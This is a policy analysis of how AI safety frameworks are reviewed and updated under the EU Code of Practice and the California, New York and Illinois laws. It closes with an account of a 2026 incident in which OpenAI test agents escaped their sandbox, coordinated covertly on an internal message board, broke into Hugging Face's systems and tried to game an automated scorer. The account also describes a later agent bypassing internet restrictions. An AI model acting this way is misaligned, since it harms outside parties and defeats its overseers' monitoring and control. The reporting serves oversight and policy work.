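Two early reactions to the draft did not address the proposal for emergency updates. In *EU’s AI Code of Practice*, written for the trade association techUK, Maiziere (2025) treated the appendix as an acknowledgement that the code would have to evolve with the technology. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) went further and called regular updates essential, because companies could then concentrate on immediate concerns without having to predict the state of the technology years ahead.

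Hugging Face also wanted to apply that reasoning to the list of risks that every company with a systemic-risk model must assess. It considered "loss of control", meaning the inability to oversee and control autonomous models, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. In March 2025 it suggested moving this risk and two others to an optional list, at least until the review in two years. Sixteen months later, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The code would still have covered part of the danger under this proposal, because cyber attacks would have stayed on the compulsory list. But the next review would have come too late for loss of control, even though the company had good reasons in 2025 to think that risk could wait.

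### The Chairs' statement of July 2025

When the final code came out, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs again recommended that the Commission present an updating mechanism with it, according to their statement as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, with contributions from independent experts and other interested parties. These reviews would not have to be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. The mechanism should also allow emergency updates "that could become effective immediately", though "only in very rare and exceptional cases".

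The July statement is clearer than the March draft about timing but vaguer about almost everything else. It does not define an emergency, provide for a later check by the AI Office, or suggest who would issue an update. The phrase "very rare" describes how often the drafters expected to need the power, but it would not help an official decide whether a given situation qualifies.

An emergency procedure would also depend on a foresight unit, or something like it, to notice the emergency. The Chairs separately recommended such a unit, with strong technical experience, because they worried that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work.

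### Whether the Commission has adopted the idea

A year after the Chairs made their request, the European Commission's page on the code, in its version of 20 July 2026, still said that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates as needed". It mentioned no emergency procedure and no review in progress. That version dates from the same month as the Hugging Face breach, so it is too early to reflect any lessons officials drew from the breach.

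Legislators also had an opportunity to add an emergency procedure when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which COBALT (2026) reports entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus replaced Article 56(6) completely, but the new paragraph contains neither an emergency procedure nor a fixed interval.

The new wording may still save some time. Previously, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together. Now the Commission assesses it and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so a disagreement with the Board would not necessarily delay a revised code.

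### Why an immediate update is legally awkward

The code is voluntary, and a company that signed it in 2025 agreed only to that year's text. The third draft's preamble reflected this by providing for updates "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates". An emergency update could therefore be formally adopted at once but would not bind a company until that company signed it. Most companies might sign within hours in a real emergency, but the one that most needed the new rule could refuse.

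One solution would be to add a clause to a revised code in which signatories accept emergency updates before knowing what they contain. Company lawyers would understandably dislike this. A precise trigger and an automatic expiry date would make the clause easier to accept, which is another reason the missing details matter. The clause would not bind companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta.

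Until the 2026 amendments, the Commission could reach those companies through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in an existing law, usually after a vote by a committee of member-state representatives. The earlier wording of Article 56(6), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allowed it to use such an act to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus removed this power. Its recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), state that approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give companies a presumption of conformity, which is the legal assumption that whoever follows a document complies with the law.

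That reasoning suits a code meant to help willing companies comply. But it also closed one of the two routes the Commission had for extending a revised code to every company. The remaining route is Article 56(9), under which the Commission may adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if the code proves inadequate. The Commission would first have to find that a code most of the industry relies on is inadequate, and then get the committee's support.

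EU law has a faster procedure. Under Article 8 of Regulation 182/2011, which governs implementing acts, the Commission can adopt an urgent act that applies immediately, normally for no more than six months, and submit it to the committee afterwards. This closely resembles what the drafters proposed in March 2025. But the Commission can use this procedure only where a law provides for it. The AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers only to the ordinary procedure in Article 5 of that regulation. An amendment to allow urgent acts could be one sentence long, but Parliament and the Council would both have to pass it.

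### What the Commission can do without changing the code

The Commission has several other tools, and some of them could be quicker than an update.

Guidance is the mildest option. Under Article 96, the Commission issues guidelines on applying the Act and updates them when it considers this necessary. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance, so new guidance can change how they must read an existing measure without requiring them to sign a new text. After an accident, for example, the AI Office could explain that a particular kind of escape from a test environment gives every company with a similar model reasonable grounds to reassess its framework. Under the third draft, the AI Office could also have disqualified a model-testing method by listing it as insufficient. However, guidance cannot add a duty that has no basis in the code or the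 Act, and a company can dispute an interpretation.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects to support enforcement. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission informs the Board and may then use its investigative powers. The article sets no deadline for this decision, and an alert leads to a review only if the Commission chooses to open one.

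Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the Board. It can do so when a company's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a company:

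- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54
- put safeguards in place, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply. The first power does not mention Article 55, so to request new safeguards on a systemic-risk model, the Commission would more naturally use the second power, which requires an evaluation first. The text sets no such condition for withdrawal, so the most drastic measure may require the fewest prior steps.

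Article 94 extends to AI companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 normally gives a business at least 10 working days to respond before authorities act, but it makes an exception for urgent measures. So EU law already allows emergency action against an individual company's model, but it has no equivalent procedure for updating the code, which applies to all signatories.

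The AI Office can also take a cooperative route, which may be the most useful one after an accident. Before requesting measures, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. The AI Office could try to use this process to get a promise that the company will revise its framework by a set date. That would supply a deadline, which the code lacks for a triggered framework assessment.

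### Orders to one company and rules for all

Article 93 raises a fair objection to emergency updates. The Chairs expected only 5 to 15 companies, so the Commission could write to each one separately, and the result would be much like a new rule. In aviation, by contrast, an authority may have to reach hundreds of operators at once, for example when an emergency airworthiness directive grounds every aircraft of one type.

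The objection is strong when the danger lies in one model, but weaker when the danger lies in a practice that all the companies share, such as a test that every laboratory trusts and that models have learned to recognise. The Commission might then have to evaluate each company's model before it could request safeguards, at a time when the AI Office would be short of staff. Withdrawing a model from sale also does not stop its developer from running it internally, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

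A single emergency update could address a practice shared by several companies, but it would apply only to those that had agreed to be bound. The Commission has only individual orders, which can reach both signatories and non-signatories, but one company at a time. In a bad enough emergency, it would probably need to be able to use emergency updates as well.

### How far a model can move between two reviews

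Two years is a long time in AI, though it is a short interval for a law. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR measured the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end of the period. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months when the required success rate is 80 per cent.

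A measure that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^3 = 8 in one year and 2^6 = 64 in two.

| Interval | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (updated Model Report for the most capable models) | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months (framework assessment) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
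| 24 months (review of the code) | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 33 months (review of the code, plus nine months of redrafting) | about 300-fold | 26-fold |

At the faster rate, if models could handle one-hour tasks when the code came out, their successors would handle eight-hour tasks after one year and 64-hour tasks after two. The last row is an unfavourable case, in which the review starts only after two years and a new text takes as long to write as the first one did, although the Chairs hoped for a lighter process. How old a rule gets depends on how long a revision takes as well as on how often one begins.

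These numbers measure the length of tasks, mostly in software, so an eight-fold increase does not mean eight times the risk. The risk from a model also depends on its safeguards, who can use it, what it tends to do without being told to, and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. Risk need not rise smoothly either. A model may improve for a year without acquiring a dangerous new ability, then cross an important threshold with a small further gain. Progress on software tasks also reveals little about the risk from biological weapons.

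The projections assume that growth continues at the same rate, which is not guaranteed. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 64-hour figure is far beyond what it can reliably test. Some parts of the code will also become outdated faster than others. A list of suitable tests may be outdated within one doubling, but a rule that someone independent of product development must oversee risk should still be useful after several.

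By the first review, the models on the market may be very different from those the drafters had in mind, and the drafters could not have checked their rules against the newer models.

### Predictability and speed

The Chairs wanted regular reviews partly "to increase predictability for providers", which matters because training a model and building its safeguards takes months of planning. A company that expects the rules to change without warning may keep its commitments vague or decline to sign. More than 1,400 people took part in drafting the code, through over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. They will have caught mistakes that a few officials working over a weekend would miss, and a mistake in an emergency update would affect every signatory at once.

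The argument for updating the code quickly is that some harms must be addressed before a consultation could finish, and that a predictable rule is of little use to a company if everyone knows it no longer works. The drafters tried to let the code adapt faster by referring to sources that are updated separately, such as incident databases, technical standards and AI Office guidance. The requirement that frameworks be state-of-the-art has a similar effect. Both reduce the need for emergency updates, but they leave companies to judge for themselves what the changing standard requires.

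The two aims conflict less if an emergency update is temporary. A company can plan around a narrow rule that expires after six months unless the normal procedure confirms it, and officials can correct a bad rule by letting it lapse. The urgent implementing acts described above already work this way, so the EU would not need to invent a method.

Even so, an emergency power with the March 2025 trigger would not cover most serious incidents. If an accident showed that the code overlooks an important danger, but did not threaten large-scale irreversible harm within days, there would be no emergency update, and the regular review could still be more than a year away. The Commission's phrase "at least every two years" allows the AI Office to start a review early, but no event obliges it to. The code does place such a duty on companies, through the "reasonable grounds" trigger. Giving the AI Office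 a similar duty, with a deadline for publishing its conclusions, would not require a power to change the code immediately, so it would avoid much of the legal difficulty and most of the objections about predictability.

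## Yearly review, incident reports and audits in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the duty to have a safety framework comes from state law. California's governor signed the first such law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

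The three laws share most of their wording. Unlike the EU code, which companies can choose whether to sign, they are mandatory. Meta declined to sign the code but must comply with SB 53 if its models and revenue meet the thresholds.

### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework, but smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

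In California and New York, the duty to report incidents covers more developers than the fines for failing to report, which apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue must therefore report an incident, but the penalty clauses provide no fine if it does not.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including its risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and response to incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York requirements identical, though the wording differs slightly. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

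None of these provisions sets a minimum standard of safety. The EU code requires frameworks to be at least state of the art, but under SB 53 a company only has to explain how it incorporates standards and best practices. A modest framework can therefore comply, and it is easier to follow than an ambitious one.

### The yearly review

Under SB 53, a large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The New York and Illinois texts repeat this clause, which does not specify who carries out the review, what they must consider or whether they must keep a record. A company that changes nothing does not have to tell anyone that it held a review. The EU code does set out what an assessment must cover.

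The yearly review is also harder to enforce than it looks. The California Legislature listed the violations for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document that complies with the law
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

The list of penalized violations does not include skipping the yearly review. The Attorney General could argue that a framework nobody has reviewed is no longer a compliant document. If the framework itself promised a yearly review, the Attorney General could more safely argue that the company had broken its own framework. New York's list also leaves out skipped reviews, though the state's penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

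Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material". The company can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

This gives the public more information than the EU code does, since the code lets signatories publish only a summary. But California officials have less information than the AI Office, because SB 53 does not require companies to send the state their frameworks.

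SB 53 also gives no official the power to reject a poor justification, such as a company's claim that competition has made an old commitment too expensive. Requiring companies to give their reasons in public still has some value, because it may deter them from making changes they would be embarrassed to defend.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, though in New York the state must agree to the alternative. These summaries could alert officials to the dangers of an unreleased model, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but they are not reviews of the framework.

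From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This makes sense, because a threshold based on computing power can become outdated when developers find ways to build dangerous models with less of it. But the legislature must pass any changes, and the yearly review does not have to cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what companies have to report.

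### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

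A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

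New York defines a critical safety incident the same way, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the Senate text before final passage. The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Under these thresholds, the theft of a model's weights would not be a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt, however dangerous the model. By then, the thief might have had the model for months. The EU code lists the theft itself as a cybersecurity breach, although companies could dispute whether they have to report it.

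Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose agent broke into a flower grower's control system, would probably have had nothing to report in any of the three states. The agent killed plants but injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and did not deceive Tarn. California likewise found that the breach of Hugging Face fell below its threshold.

Only the deception category covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose a model disabled the software that monitored it during ordinary work and then gave its developer a false account. This could fall into that category even if an engineer noticed within minutes. But the developer would have to conclude that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the developer's judgment. The same behavior would not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception.

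SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting rules do, including theft of model weights that results only in property damage. The chapter protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. An employee could therefore be protected because they work on a kind of theft that the company does not have to report.

### What happens to the reports

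California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the limit is 72 hours, and the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same 72-hour limit for Illinois, where reports go to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require disclosure within 24 hours. In California and New York, this disclosure goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

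The starting point of a reporting deadline may matter as much as its length. New York's deadline runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a developer learned enough from its logs on 1 March to reasonably believe this, but its investigators confirmed the incident only on 12 March. The New York report would be due on 4 March, but in California the developer might argue that it "discovered" the incident on 12 March and had until 27 March.

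SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 does not require regular updates or a root cause analysis, so California may receive only the company's early account of an accident.

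California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports under public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a similar report from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law. The Illinois bill requires a corresponding report from 2029.

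Yearly reports could show legislators whether a type of incident is becoming more common. They will be less useful to other developers that want to learn from a particular accident, because the state will have to leave out much of the detail. So few companies are large enough to be covered that a useful description might reveal which one was involved.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
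|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Material change | New text and justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
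| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

The New York date appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the two waves in Illinois.

### An incident leads to a report, but not to a framework review

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to review its framework after a critical safety incident, and the Illinois bill's provisions on frameworks and incident reports do not either. If an incident happened a month after the yearly review, the developer could report it on time and not review the framework for another 11 months. Under the EU code, the same incident could give the developer reasonable grounds to reassess immediately, though the code sets no deadline.

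A company can create the missing trigger itself. One of the ten topics in a framework is how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". If a company promises in its framework to hold a review within 30 days of a serious accident, it must keep that promise or risk a penalty. But the word "any" appears to allow a company to have no criteria, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against a precise promise that the state could enforce.

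New York might be able to do more without a new law. The RAISE Act allows its office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The office could therefore ask each company what it changed in its framework after an incident, or why it changed nothing. It is less clear that the office could order a review, because the clause concerns information, but a company would struggle to answer credibly without reviewing its framework.

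Adding a trigger to the existing definition would do little on its own. A company whose model had contributed to 50 deaths would presumably re-examine its framework without being told to, if only because investigators and courts would soon ask about it. The trigger would be most useful in deception cases, where nobody has been hurt and the company might prefer to treat the deception as a technical fault. To cover accidents like Tarn's, the legislature would also have to lower the threshold.

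A high reporting threshold keeps minor reports from taking up the time of a small state office, and it fits the California Legislature's aim of not burdening smaller companies. The threshold for a review could be lower. A state could require a large developer to review its framework after a lesser accident or a near miss, record its conclusions, and show them to officials on request. This would give the office very little extra to read.

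### Outside audits

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether a company's account of its own compliance is true. The group expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 helps whistleblowers by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the channel works only if an employee notices a problem and is willing to report it.

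MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law omitted the third-party audits in earlier drafts. Illinois requires these audits every year from 1 January 2028, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond California and New York.

In the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

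The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. The audit improves on California's yearly review because an outsider has to check that the review took place and that the company followed its framework.

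The audit concerns compliance, so the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. The audit clause also covers only the bill's section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might never check whether the company had wrongly decided that an accident was too small to report. The drafters may have intended audits to cover incident reporting, since a clause on equivalent federal laws refers to such audits.

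The audits also run on a fixed schedule. An accident in February does not bring forward an audit due in December, and the auditor does not have to investigate what caused the accident.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when the governor signed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must regularly review these criteria. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for example because of conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

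Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A developer might still want an audit as evidence that it took care, in case someone sues it over harm from its model. SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant in such a case, but not conclusive.

The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not sell or conduct covered audits in California. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. A dishonest auditor who was removed from the registry could no longer sell or conduct covered audits in the state.

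SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but don't require large developers to use them. Illinois requires audits, but these begin a year before California's registry has to exist. The two approaches might eventually support each other if developers hire auditors from the California registry for their Illinois audits. Until then, the companies facing the first compulsory audits will have considerable freedom to choose their auditors.

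### How Anthropic loosened its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. It weakened the company's original commitment to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models. The company therefore promised to tell the public more while keeping more freedom to continue development.

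Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

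Critics saw this as the loss of the policy's most important promise. The news outlet Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports, but he told *Time* that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on competitors also means the promise fails in a close race, when a pause is most necessary, because every company can point to the others.

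Anthropic's argument about the tests is fairly strong, because a threshold that nobody can measure provides little protection. Its argument about competitors is plausible for a single company, but by making it Anthropic effectively concedes that voluntary commitments cannot solve the problem. That is a reason to want legal requirements that apply to every developer.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to publish and justify this revision. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Under that arrangement, Anthropic had to publicly justify only material changes to the compliance framework.

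SB 53 does not completely settle whether the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a framework. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that the policy fits this description whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework, and that it had clearly identified which document that was. The answer would have made little practical difference in this case, because Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons anyway.

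The separation matters more for enforcement, because a company can put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and less demanding ones in the legal framework, which the state can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk still covers the voluntary policy, so the company cannot knowingly misrepresent what it is doing. But it can openly withdraw a voluntary promise without breaking its legal framework. An Illinois auditor would check compliance with the legal framework and would not have to mention that the company had dropped a stronger commitment elsewhere.

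## The reviews that followed the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI investigated the breach itself. It also let in outside researchers, but it chose the dates they could examine, and their questions needed its approval.

### A narrower review one week earlier

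OpenAI had already investigated its agents' activity that month. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal service that supplies them with software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, paused some evaluations, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. It approved a restart on 7 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the runs that followed.

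The leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using the service as a message board. Another team had seen an agent do this in late May and had also seen forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, which might have shown investigators what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

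The outage triggered a quick review. The review failed because the reviewers treated the outage as a security fault to repair, when it was also a sign of what the agents had learned to do. A legal duty to review the framework after a near miss would have helped only if someone had recognised the outage as one.

### From the attack to the reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
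| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity. OpenAI begins to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, agree to investigate. |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference. |
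| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run. |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to the Black Hat talk described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

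OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works) and raises an alarm, but had not switched it on for the evaluations involved. The company now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

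### What OpenAI concluded about itself

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board on temporary controls. A week later it added that it would take the completed review to this committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, under the Preparedness Framework. So the company planned to investigate the accident first and consider the framework afterwards, which is sensible because nobody can judge whether a framework was at fault before knowing what happened. But OpenAI gave no date for the second step.

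The company traced the agents' behaviour partly to training. Some training runs had rewarded agents for reaching a goal by unintended means, which made attempts to probe the surrounding systems more common. The test made the problem worse because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

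OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get by default. It later found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. This suggests that the company had applied its strictest controls to the wrong situation, since a model being tested for hacking with its refusals reduced needs at least as much supervision as one that customers use.

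OpenAI is less forthcoming about its own organisation. It accepts that it should have responded earlier to the first signals, but its summary does not explain why the team that saw them in May did not alert the people who needed to know. OpenAI was still reviewing its practices for passing on such warnings when it published the summary. This may be the most important part for a review of the framework, because a better test or a stronger barrier will not help if a warning does not reach the right people.

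The new rules address the failure of early July. OpenAI is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. When the most severe alerts go off, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It also plans to centralise incident response, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

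### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates its restart to 28 August.

The restart came two days after the reports were published, so the public had little chance to comment on 128 pages of findings beforehand. The outside investigators had not assessed OpenAI's planned fixes, because the agreement excluded those fixes from their work. OpenAI had drafts of the investigators' work well before publication, but it alone judged whether its repairs were good enough.

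The repairs did not work everywhere. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It later held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No regulator had ordered these expensive decisions, so it would be unfair to call OpenAI's response a show for the public. The decisions also suggest that the August review left at least one important gap.

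### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, rather than the two days OpenAI originally planned. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August, after they questioned how it had put the data together, and on 15 August, after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

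The parties agreed on seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what they did, what reasoning they gave, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. It also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period, 7 to 13 July.

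The dates left out the message boards that agents had used since May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. Other exclusions concerned the subject matter. The team could not investigate:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- how well the safeguards had worked
- how far the intrusion had spread
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were sound

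Anyone reviewing OpenAI's framework would need answers to most of these questions. The outside investigation was a good study of what the agents did during one week, but it could not establish whether the company's rules were adequate.

The team had unusually deep access, within limits. It received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not run the main model from the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and it had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems directly.

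The extra visits gave the investigators more evidence and let them correct a misreading. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Until then the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage in a project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published account might well have contained this mistake.

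The team found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve by permitted means, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had described it on 21 July as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. The agents could already work out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

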